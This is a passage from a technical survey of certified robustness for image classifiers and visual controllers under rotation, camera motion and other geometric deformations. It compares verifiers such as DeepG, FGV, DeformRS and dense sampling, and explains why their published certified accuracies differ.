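Hu, Liu and colleagues, who made MetaRoom, had earlier developed two smoothing methods for camera motion. Camera-motion smoothing (2022) takes a vote over images from random camera poses, so the deployed classifier must be able to obtain those images. Their later pixel-wise smoothing instead adds noise to the received image and covers the range of poses with a dense set of samples, much as Li and colleagues do for image rotation. Both methods need a point cloud of the scene to compute the certificate.

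Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, apply dense sampling to detectors that combine a camera with a laser scanner. They rotate or shift the car in front in a driving simulator and record what both sensors receive at each sampled position. The deployed detector adds noise of size σ_x to the picture and σ_p to the laser points, and reports the median of its outputs. Let M_x and M_p be the sampling gaps for the picture and the laser points. The median confidence at any position is then at least the lowest value, among the sampled positions, of the percentile

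Φ(−√((M_x/σ_x)² + (M_p/σ_p)²)).

If the two ratios are 0.6 and 0.8, the root is 1 and the percentile is the 16th. So if the detector's 16th-percentile confidence is at least 0.8 at every sampled position, its median confidence is at least 0.8 everywhere in the range.

A simulator provides no formula for bounding M_x and M_p. COMMIT assumes that within a small enough step, no intermediate position differs more from the step's ends than the ends differ from each other. COMMIT checks this assumption on examples but does not prove it. A thin object that appears briefly between two sampled positions could violate it, so the certificates are conditional on that assumption.

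### Controllers that act on pictures

A robot's safety depends on where it ends up after acting on many images, so a constant label is the wrong property to certify. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) computes which states a system can reach when a neural network steers it from images alone.

They split the scene into objects and give each its own movement. In Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links, the first link rotates about a fixed point. The second rotates about its joint and also moves with the end of the first. DeepG supplies linear bounds for each object and for its mask α, which is 1 where the object covers a pixel and 0 elsewhere. They then layer the objects according to

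pixel = α · object + (1 − α) · background.

This formula covers objects that hide one another, which no single deformation of the whole picture can do. A second verifier carries the bounds through the layering, the controller, and then the equations of motion. This produces a box that contains every possible next state, and the next step starts from that box.

For 100-by-100-pixel images, bounding the picture took between 4.3 seconds for a pendulum and 26.2 seconds for Acrobot. The boxes grew with every step, and for Acrobot they grew faster when the images were larger. Estornell and colleagues note that the method needs a known state and a scene that can be split into objects, which suits simulators. A real robot would need a further guarantee that the simulated pictures match its camera's images.

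A weaker guarantee is possible for larger systems. In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot arm whose fixed camera shifts by up to 1 millimetre along each axis and 1 degree about each. They drew one random camera pose for each of 200 starting situations and recorded how far the arm's commands changed. The change in a new situation is no larger than the second-largest recorded change with a probability of at least 99%. Their training method reduced the median bound from 0.191 to 0.111, in units of the robot's commands. The bound assumes that the new camera pose is drawn at random from the same distribution, so an attacker who chooses the pose could exceed it.

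### Point clouds as input

*3DeformRS* (2022) extends the smoothing method of Alfarra and colleagues to classifiers that take the point cloud itself as input. Moving the points involves no interpolation and no border, so the smoothing radius for shifts and for rotations about one fixed axis also holds when the classifier receives a cloud that has already been moved.

The angles of general rotations still don't add when the rotations are combined, and the discrepancy grows quickly with the angle. Swapping the order of two 10-degree turns about perpendicular axes changes the result by 1.7 degrees, while swapping two 60-degree turns changes it by 58 degrees. A classifier that applies three random angles to an already rotated point cloud is therefore not averaging over the summed angles, so the simple radius does not apply.

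Scanning a moved object also produces different points than moving the points of an existing scan, even if they are moved exactly. When a real car turns, the laser beams hit different spots on it, and its far side comes into view. COMMIT therefore records new scans in the simulator, but this means giving up the exact formula.

### From the model to a real camera

A homography certificate for a yaw of up to 5 degrees guarantees that the network gives the same label to every picture computed from a given photograph by a yaw in that range, with a fixed focal length, interpolation rule and border. Extending this guarantee to photographs from a camera that really turns also requires a bound on the difference between the computed and real pictures at every angle.

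With dense sampling and pixel noise, this difference only has to fit within the unused margin R − M, which was 0.28 in the earlier example. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that margin allows a change of about one brightness level out of 256 per value. Sensor noise or a slight change in exposure can easily exceed it. With linear pixel bounds, one would widen the bounds at each pixel by the largest error there.

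When the camera moves sideways by t, the formula, which assumes a plane at distance Z₀, misplaces a point at distance Z by f · t · |1/Z − 1/Z₀| pixels. For a person 5 metres away in front of a wall at 10 metres, a 10-centimetre move gives an error of 10 pixels at f = 1,000 and about half a pixel at f = 48. The error in pixels is much smaller at low resolution, though half a pixel can still matter at a sharp edge.

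New content at the border is harder to bound. In the 5-degree example, up to 4.8 columns of a 32-pixel image show content missing from the original photograph. Durand and colleagues certified 34% of CIFAR-10 images for yaws of up to 2.5 degrees with black borders and 42% with mirrored ones, but a real scene would match neither type of border. If the camera only turns, starting from a wider photograph and cropping it after the warp avoids the problem. Otherwise, the verifier has to allow the unknown pixels any value from 0 to 1, and the proof succeeds only if the predicted class stays the same for all of those values.

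## What a pixel-norm certificate covers and a deformation certificate does not

A pixel-norm certificate covers a ball in pixel space, which has 3,072 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 photograph. The ball extends in every dimension, so it includes any small enough change to the image, whether it comes from an attacker, sensor noise or a slight rotation. A rotation certificate covers only a curve, because only the angle varies, and an affine certificate covers a six-dimensional surface. Neither the curve nor the surface has any volume in pixel space, so nearly every image close to a covered one is not covered.

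### One changed pixel

Suppose the picture of the white stroke has an odd number of pixels in each direction, and one pixel of the stroke lies exactly at the centre. Rotation leaves this pixel in place, so its value is 1 in every rotated copy. If someone rotates the picture by 10 degrees and then lowers the centre pixel to 0.99, no angle reproduces the result, so even a certificate for all angles does not cover it.

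A classifier certified against every rotation of an image can still fail when one pixel changes slightly. For example, suppose a classifier answers "1" if the centre pixel is at least 0.995 and "blank" otherwise. On an image of a 1 that it classifies correctly at every angle from −180 to 180 degrees, an exact verifier would certify the full range. But lowering the centre pixel by 0.01 changes the answer, and the pixel-norm radius is only 0.005.

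In the opposite case, a second classifier answers "1" if the 20 pixels of the clean stroke sum to more than 10. They sum to 20 in the clean picture, and removing 10 takes an L2 distance of at least 10/√20, so the certified radius is 2.2. This classifier tolerates a lot of pixel noise, but a sideways shift of one pixel empties the column and changes the answer to "blank". In general, neither kind of guarantee implies the other.

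Adding deformation parameters does not make a deformation certificate cover every pixel change that a pixel-norm certificate covers. Even the free vector field only moves and averages brightness values already in the picture, so it cannot make any pixel brighter than the brightest one or put a red speck on a grey wall.

Pixel-norm certificates have a weaker version of this problem when the attacker uses a different norm. Cullen and colleagues calculate that, for an image with d pixel values, an L2 certificate of radius r covers every change with an L-infinity norm of up to r/√d, but may not cover larger ones. For r = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, that limit is 0.009, or about two of the 255 brightness steps. A deformation certificate alone guarantees no pixel radius, because the images it covers form a curve in pixel space, and a curve cannot contain a ball.

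### What takes an image off the curve

Suppose a certificate covers shifts of the stroke by up to two pixels left or right, with bilinear interpolation and a black border. In every covered picture, the stroke occupies one column or two neighbouring columns, and the values in each row sum to 1. The table shows what some common operations do to the picture with a half-pixel shift, where both columns have the value 0.5.

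| Operation | Values across a row | L2 distance to the nearest covered picture |
|---|---|---|
| Saving with 256 brightness levels | 0.502, 0.502 | 0.01 |
| Bicubic instead of bilinear shift | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.40 |
| A second half-pixel shift | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.4 |
| Moving the lower half one pixel further | differs between the halves | 2.1 |
| Shrinking to half size and enlarging again | 0.25 in four columns | 2.2 |

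The bicubic row uses a common version of the rule, with negative values set to black. The resizing row uses averages over two-by-two pixel blocks and applies when the stroke's two columns fall in different blocks.

Changing the padding rule has no effect here because the picture's border is already black. In a colour photograph 32 pixels wide, a two-pixel shift leaves 192 values for the padding rule to fill. If a mirrored border fills them with a brightness of 0.3 instead of black, the distance between the two shifted images is 4.2. The rotation certificates of Li and colleagues avoid this problem because their classifier masks the corners.

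JPEG compression also takes an image off the curve. It divides the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Each rounding error spreads over the whole block, and in general no shift or rotation reproduces the result.

Adding a second deformation creates a problem even without resampling. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer and colleagues point out that rotation and shift are often not additive when combined, even if each is additive alone. Rotating by 10 degrees and then shifting by 2 pixels gives a position 0.35 pixels away from the one the reverse order gives. Scenes with several moving objects are harder still. Estornell and colleagues note that an earlier exact method allowed only a rotation combined with a translation, which cannot describe two objects that move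 separately.

An angle beyond the stated range is also outside the certified set, but the classifier does not necessarily get worse just past the limit. Li and colleagues recomputed their ImageNet certificates for wider rotations combined with brightness changes of up to 0.2. Certified accuracy was 26.8% for 30 degrees, 26.2% for 35 and 21.8% for 45.

They also tested a classifier on damage that no certificate covers. The classifier had certificates against combinations of blur, shift, brightness and contrast. They measured its ordinary accuracy on 500 images for each of 19 kinds of damage at the highest standard severity. The table shows some of the results.

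| Damage | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, smoothed | ImageNet, undefended | ImageNet, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 70.8% | 71.8% | 33.6% | 31.6% |
| Pixelation | 42.0% | 76.0% | 19.6% | 55.6% |
| Elastic warp | 71.4% | 74.4% | 14.8% | 23.6% |
| Brightness | 82.4% | 71.8% | 56.8% | 35.8% |
| Average of all 19 | 53.9% | 67.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |

The smoothed classifier handles pixelation much better than the undefended network, probably because its training included blurred images. For JPEG compression, the differences are within sampling error. The smoothed classifier does worse than the undefended network under strong brightness changes, although brightness is one of the four changes it was built for. Li and colleagues suspect that the damage is too severe, since even people find some of these images hard to recognise. A certificate against one set of changes is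 therefore a poor guide to how a classifier handles others.

### Methods that carry a pixel margin

Some methods cover a tube around the curve as well as the curve itself. With dense sampling, the tube is as wide as the unused margin R − M.

Li and colleagues turn this margin into a joint certificate. It covers a range of angles, brightness shifts of up to b and any further change with an L2 norm of up to r, provided that

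R > √((M + r)² + (σb/σ_b)²).

With the earlier values R = 0.58, M = 0.3, σ = 0.25 and b = σ_b = 0.2, the largest possible r is just over 0.22.

DistSPT also has a margin, E, but resampling uses up much of it. Fischer and colleagues count both interpolation and rounding to 256 brightness levels as part of the error that E must cover. The largest error they found left 0.26 of the margin for anything else on CIFAR-10 and 0.29 on ImageNet.

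Linear pixel bounds give a less predictable margin. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020), which builds on DeepG, describes the region DeepG certifies as an over-approximation of the deformed images. A successful proof therefore also covers some images that no deformation in the range produces, but this extra coverage is a by-product of loose bounds. In evenly coloured areas the two bounding lines nearly coincide, so a changed pixel there falls outside them. Splitting the parameter range into smaller pieces also removes most of the extra coverage, so the settings that certify the most images tend to have the least of it.

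Smoothing over angles alone provides no pixel margin. If the classifier that looks at the centre pixel votes over random rotations of the received image, the altered centre pixel stays at 0.99 in every copy, so every vote is wrong.

### How much room 0.05 gives

Li and colleagues computed joint certificates for an extra L2 change of up to 0.05. The table compares them with certificates for the same deformation and brightness range without the extra change. The last two columns give the undefended network's accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, without and with the extra change.

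| Dataset and range | Certified, without | Certified, with | Undefended, without | Undefended, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10°, brightness ±0.1 | 70.2% | 64.2% | 56.8% | 29.6% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±30°, brightness ±0.2 | 61.4% | 55.2% | 9.0% | 0.4% |
| ImageNet, rotation ±30°, brightness ±0.2 | 26.8% | 26.6% | 21.2% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±30%, brightness ±0.3 | 54.2% | 51.2% | 11.6% | 2.6% |
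| ImageNet, scaling ±30%, brightness ±0.3 | 23.4% | 22.6% | 8.8% | 4.8% |

The loss in certified accuracy depends on the pixel noise σ. The largest radius the procedure can certify is about 3σ. For CIFAR-10 rotations, σ was 0.05, so the extra change takes up a third of that maximum and certified accuracy loses 6 points. For CIFAR-10 scaling, σ was 0.12 and the loss was 3 points. On ImageNet, σ was 0.5 and the loss for rotation was 0.2 points, or one image in 500.

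Certification also took longer, presumably because each vote had to meet a higher threshold. For CIFAR-10 rotations within 30 degrees, the time per image rose from 157 to 520 seconds.

A guarantee that covers pixel noise of size 0.05 is useful against an attacker who can add a little noise. On CIFAR-10 with rotations within 10 degrees, noise of that size cuts the undefended network's accuracy almost in half. But Li and colleagues describe these combinations as a model of an attacker "who does not precisely perform the specified transformation", and 0.05 is too small for that. It allows one colour value to change by only 13 brightness steps, or every value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by a quarter of a step.

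Rounding pixel values to save a rotated image can by itself exceed the allowance of about 0.05. If the rounding errors are spread evenly over the values inside the circular mask, they have a combined L2 norm of about 0.056 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on ImageNet. A second rotation adds much larger errors. Even after blurring, the largest that Fischer and colleagues found were 0.51 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet, or 10 and 18 times the allowance.

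An allowance of 0.05 has almost no effect on the ImageNet results, so a larger one looks feasible there. Covering typical rounding would take about a quarter of the maximum radius of 1.5. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.05, the maximum is 0.15, so an allowance for a second rotation would need several times as much noise and would lower accuracy on clean images.

### Images that no pixel radius reaches

A deformation certificate covers very few of the images near each input, but it includes images much farther away than a pixel-norm certificate can. Rotating an ImageNet photograph by 30 degrees can change it by an L2 distance on the order of 100, assuming that pixel values vary by about 0.25 around their mean and that the rotation replaces most of them with unrelated values. This is far above the smoothing ceiling of 3.8σ, yet dense sampling certified 30.4% of the ImageNet test images for this range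 of rotations.

Better pixel-norm certificates would not cover these deformations, because a ball large enough to include the deformed images would also contain pictures of other things. Durand and colleagues similarly note that attacks bounded by a pixel norm cannot directly represent camera motion.

Protection against both large rotations and small pixel changes therefore requires a certificate for the combination. Separate rotation and pixel-norm certificates for the same clean image are not enough, because neither covers a rotated image with pixel noise added. The joint certificates cover only noise added after the deformation. If an attacker changes the clean image first and then rotates it, interpolation usually shrinks the change, but the proof still needs a bound on what remains.

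### Limits that all certificates share

Pixel-norm and deformation certificates share some weaknesses. For example, both can prove that a network's label stays constant when that label is wrong, and the proof is as sound as one for a correct label. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* starts from images that a network already mislabels and uses DeepG to prove that they stay mislabelled over a range of geometric parameters.

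A certificate also applies only to the image it was computed for. The 30.4% on ImageNet comes from 500 photographs, so the share among similar photographs could easily be 4 points higher or lower. It may be quite different for photographs from another source. Cullen and colleagues stress that the standard test collections are too uniform to predict a method's performance elsewhere.

Cullen and colleagues argue in a position paper that certification does not yet provide security. A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest image with a different label, but the current label may be the result of an attack. The certified image could be clean, or it could be an altered image whose nearest neighbour with another label is either the clean image or another altered one. These cases cannot be distinguished from the radius. Altered images may tend to have smaller radii because they lie close to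 a boundary, but no theorem guarantees this. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable signal is a missing certificate.

They add that certificates can help an attacker, since a published radius shows where searching is pointless, so they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also fear that operators who trust a guarantee will neglect other protections, which they call "security theater".

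Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee is better than none, but they think complacency is the more likely outcome. They support this mainly by analogy to differential privacy, a technique for limiting what published statistics reveal about individuals. Critics there have warned that formal guarantees can become advertising. The worry is reasonable, but how people respond to robustness certificates is still an open question.

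The argument about altered images applies only in part to deformations. Most deformation certificates require the clean image, so an operator who has only a received photograph cannot compute one and mistake it for evidence that the photograph is genuine. An engineer certifying a labelled test set already knows the correct labels. IndivSPT can certify received images, but the label it proves unchanged may still be wrong.

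An attacker gains little from a published range of certified angles, because it is easy to try every whole degree anyway. The published deformation class may be more useful, since it shows which kinds of change the proof doesn't cover.

Cullen and colleagues also complain that a user can learn almost nothing about risk from an L2 radius of 2. The complaint applies much less to a range in degrees, but it does apply to a radius in cosine coefficients.

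Their concern about false confidence applies even more here. A user who reads "certified for rotations of up to 30 degrees" will probably think of any tilted photograph, including one that a phone has resized and compressed. Fischer and colleagues warned in 2020 that regulators in particular need to understand exactly which property a method certifies, or they may approve safety-critical systems because of a misconception.

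The position paper is about attackers, but many users of deformation certificates are more concerned with normal operation. Cohen and colleagues present Super-DeepG as a tool for safety-critical systems that must work as expected in those conditions. When an aircraft is landing, there may be no attacker altering pixels, so a lack of protection against adversarial noise matters less. Interpolation, rounding and sensor noise matter more because they affect every image the system processes. A rotation certificate alone covers none of these except the one interpolation rule it assumes.

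## Why published figures for the same rotation differ

For CIFAR-10 photographs rotated by up to 10 degrees in either direction, published certified accuracies range from 21.8% to 91.8%. Alfarra and colleagues report the highest figure for their own method, DeformRS, and quote the lowest for Semantify-NN. Li and colleagues certified 70.6% by dense sampling and list 37% for DistSPT. The usual figure for DeepG is 62.5%, but Cohen and colleagues got 65% when they reran it in 2026. They also measured 63.2% for FGV on a network trained to suit FGV.

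| | DeformRS | Dense sampling | DeepG | FGV | DistSPT | Semantify-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified share | 91.8% | 70.6% | 62.5% (rerun: 65%) | 63.2% | 37% | 21.8% |
| What stays constant | average over rotations, as their centre moves | label of the rotated image | label of the rotated image | label of the rotated image | label of the rotated image | label of the rotated image |
| Classifier's input | clean image | received image | received image | received image | received image | received image |
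| Guarantee | statistical | statistical | deterministic | deterministic | statistical | deterministic |
| Network and training | 18 layers; rotated images | rotated, noisy images | 4 layers; rotated images, adversarial noise | 4 layers; matched to FGV | 18 layers; rotated, noisy images | – |
| Clean accuracy | 93.1% | 82.6% (its 30° classifier) | 71.2% (rerun: 74%) | 80.5% | 72% (base network) | – |
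| Test images | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Best setting picked per radius | yes, from eight | no | no | no | no, built for 30° | – |

The dashes are there because Alfarra and colleagues quote the Semantify-NN figure without its network or clean accuracy.

### Two figures for DeepG

Alfarra and colleagues list DeepG at 87.8% for this setting, while Li and colleagues list it at 62.5% and Fischer and colleagues, in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, at 62.51%. In the original DeepG paper, Balunović and colleagues drew 100 test images and discarded those that the network mislabelled even without rotation, so 87.8% is a share of the correctly classified images. Multiplying it by the network's accuracy of 71.2% gives 62.51%.

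Certified accuracy counts all test images, so 62.5% is the right kind of figure for a comparison, but it multiplies two rates from different samples: the network's 71.2% accuracy and the 87.8% of correctly classified images that DeepG certified. Fischer and colleagues reran DeepG on 100 images. The network classified 74 correctly and DeepG certified 65 of those, which matches the original 87.8%. No whole number of certificates out of 71 correct images would give that rate, so the 71.2% was presumably measured on a larger sample. Certified accuracy on the 100 images is 65%. Cohen and colleagues found the same 74 and 65 in 2026.

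Alfarra and colleagues claim that DeformRS improves on DeepG by 4 points, which is 91.8 minus 87.8. The difference is 27 to 29 points if both percentages are calculated over all test images. It is 11 points if both are calculated over only the images each method classifies correctly, of which DeformRS certifies 98.7%. Using different denominators therefore understated their method's lead on this measure.

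The same mistake affects their comparison for a small shear combined with a rotation of up to 2 degrees. They list DeepG at 54.2%, but that is the share certified among correctly classified images. Its network was only 68.5% accurate, so DeepG certified 37.1% of all images, and their claimed lead grows from 37 points to 54. On MNIST, the correction only lowers the figure from 87.8% to 87.0%, because the network there was 99.1% accurate.

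Another entry in their comparison is out of date. They list dense sampling at 63.8%, from an early version of the work by Li and colleagues, who later published 70.6%. Unlike the previous correction, this one reduces DeformRS's lead, from 28 points to 21.

### One network, two verifiers

A low certified accuracy can mean that the classifier makes mistakes on rotated images, or only that the verifier fails to prove the classifier correct on them. Running several verifiers on the same network can separate these causes. Cohen and colleagues did this with DeepG's noise-trained network and with the network Yang and colleagues trained for FGV. The two networks have the same architecture but different weights.

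| Verifier | Noise-trained network, 100 images | FGV-trained network, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| FGV | 23% | 63.2% |
| Super-DeepG | 65% | 63.1% |

On the noise-trained network, Super-DeepG certifies 42 percentage points more images than FGV, which certifies 23%. Super-DeepG certifies about the same share of images on both networks, but FGV's figure alone would suggest that the noise-trained network is far less robust than the FGV-trained one. The two verifiers' results on the FGV-trained network again match by design.

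On the noise-trained network, FGV certified far fewer images than Super-DeepG, even with much more computing time. It certified 6% of the images with pieces of 0.002 degrees, 19% with pieces of 0.0002 degrees, and 23% with pieces of 0.00002 degrees. Making the pieces ten times smaller again left the figure at 23% and took 443 seconds per image. Super-DeepG certified 65% with pieces of one degree, in 1.9 seconds per image. DeepG also certified 65%, but took 40 minutes per image.

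FGV levels off surprisingly early. In exact arithmetic, interval bounds converge to the network's true scores as the pieces shrink, so the certified share should keep rising towards the true share. Rounding is a likely cause. A piece of 0.000002 degrees moves even a corner pixel by less than a millionth of a pixel, which is about the spacing between single-precision numbers the size of the pixel's coordinates.

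The interval method that Balunović and colleagues used as a baseline did about as badly on their network. It certified 21 of the 100 images, or 28.4% of those the network classified correctly. Semantify-NN's 21.8% is close to these results, and it also loses precision by bounding each operation separately. Loose bounds may therefore be the main reason its figure is low, but this is a guess because the methods haven't been run on the same network.

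### How much a better proof could add

The share of images that withstand an attack is an upper limit on the share that any sound method can certify for the same classifier. If the attack finds a deformation that makes the classifier mislabel an image, no sound method can certify that image.

Li and colleagues report that their smoothed classifier labelled 76.4% of 500 images correctly under attack, and they certified 70.6%. Apart from the small chance of a false certificate, the true worst-case accuracy on these images lies between the two figures. Even a perfect proof technique could therefore raise the certified figure by at most 5.8 points (29 images), and any further gain would require a better classifier.

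The range is even narrower for DeepG's network. Balunović and colleagues tried 100 random rotations on each of the 74 correctly classified images and changed the label of 8 (10.8%). DeepG certified 65 of the remaining 66, so the 65% is almost exactly the network's robustness on those images, and a better verifier could add at most one.

Dense sampling has higher certified accuracy than DeepG because its classifier gets more of the unrotated images right. DeepG certifies 87.8% of the images its network classifies correctly. For dense sampling the share is about 85%, if its 10-degree classifier is as accurate on unrotated images as its 30-degree one. Smoothing helps indirectly, by making it possible to certify larger and more accurate networks.

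### Why 91.8% is so high

The difference in clean accuracy explains about half of the 21-point gap in certified accuracy between DeformRS and dense sampling. The DeformRS classifier labels 93.1% of the clean images correctly, compared with about 82.6% for dense sampling. The other half arises because certified accuracy is about 12 points lower than clean accuracy for dense sampling, but only 1.3 points lower for DeformRS.

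DeformRS loses so little because a certified rotation leaves most of the angles it averages over unchanged. The network behind the 91.8% uses uniform noise with λ = 54 degrees, so it averages over a window of angles from −54 to 54 degrees. Rotating the image by up to 10 degrees moves this window by the same amount, which leaves at least 98 of its 108 degrees in place.

Under the radius formula, the certificate needs pA − pB to be at least 10/54, or 0.19. An average of 0.59 for the correct label is enough if the runner-up gets the rest. Even if the base network mislabeled every rotation between −10 and 10 degrees, pA would be 0.81 and the certified radius 34 degrees, provided the network was right and fully confident at all other angles in the window. The verifiers for ordinary networks would reject the same network on the same image.

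The leniency is not a flaw in itself, since the smoothed classifier gives the right answer in this example. But that classifier averages over rotations of the clean image, so the 91.8% is not a lower bound on the accuracy of any classifier that sees only rotated photographs. The 70.6% is such a bound, at least for the test images.

Alfarra and colleagues present only Semantify-NN as a direct comparison under the same threat model, in which the attacker controls only the angle, and they report a 70-point improvement over it. But Semantify-NN, like DeepG, bounds an ordinary network's output on the rotated image, so the objection to the comparison with DeepG applies to this one too.

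Choosing the best setting for each radius had little effect at 10 degrees. Of the eight noise levels that Alfarra and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, seven gave certified accuracies between 87.6% and 91.8%. The eighth, λ = 180 degrees, gave 40.0%. Its training probably went wrong, since its accuracy was only 43.3% even at radius zero. The choice matters more when one reads the figures for several radii together. At 60 degrees, the best figure is 85.2%, from a network with λ = 126 degrees, while the network with λ = 54 degrees certifies nothing.

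### Where DistSPT loses its points

DistSPT's smoothed classifier is correct on 56% of the images, 16 points below its base network. Much of this loss probably comes from angles at which the network is not robust to the interpolation error. Certified accuracy at 10 degrees is another 19 points lower, because the smoothed classifier labels some images correctly but with a certified radius below 10 degrees.

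Fischer and colleagues did not publish a figure for exactly 10 degrees, but 10 degrees lies between the lower quartile and the median of their radii. If they computed those statistics over correctly classified images only, the share of images certified at 10 degrees must be between 28% and 42%, which is consistent with the 37% that Li and colleagues list.

The result also depends on the amount of computation. Reducing the number of random angles per image from 200 to 50 cut the time per image from 96 to 24 seconds, but it also lowered the lower quartile of the radius from 6.8 to 1.9 degrees and accuracy from 56% to 54%. Fischer and colleagues trained the network and set the error bound for rotations of up to 30 degrees, so a version built for 10 degrees might certify more.

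The methods also differ in preprocessing, which is not visible in their certified accuracies. DistSPT and dense sampling use the circular mask, but DeepG does not. When Fischer and colleagues added the mask to DeepG, the number of certified images fell from 65 to 32. They then retrained the network with the mask, which raised the number of correctly classified images to 78, but DeepG certified only 23 of them with the mask in place. They do not explain the drop. Because of it, giving every method the same masked images is not enough to make the comparison fair.

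### Sample size and failure probability

DeepG certified 65 of 100 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 74% for the share it would certify among all similar images. This result is compatible with both FGV's 63.2% and dense sampling's 70.6%. Dense sampling certified 353 of 500 images, which gives an interval of about 66% to 74%. FGV's figure comes from 10,000 images and is accurate to about one percentage point, so the difference between FGV and dense sampling is larger than chance would explain.

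The choice between a statistical and a deterministic guarantee explains almost none of the differences in the table. At a failure probability of 0.001 per image, false certificates should inflate the result by at most 0.1 percentage points on average. DistSPT allows a failure probability of 0.01 for its vote over angles, and its error bound may also fail for up to 1% of images. Together these come to about 2 points, far less than the gaps between the methods.

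### Questions for a published figure

| Row of the table | Question |
|---|---|
| Certified share | Is this a share of all test images or only of the correctly classified ones? |
| What stays constant | Must the label be right at every angle, or only on average over many angles? |
| Classifier's input | Does the proof still apply if the classifier gets only the rotated photograph? |
| Guarantee | How likely is a false certificate, and are there images for which the bound may not hold? |
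| Network and training | Has anyone run another verifier or an attack on the same network? |
| Clean accuracy | How many points does the method lose between clean and certified accuracy? |
| Test images | Is the difference from the next method larger than the sampling error? |
| Best setting picked per radius | Can a single classifier reach all the figures listed for different radii? |
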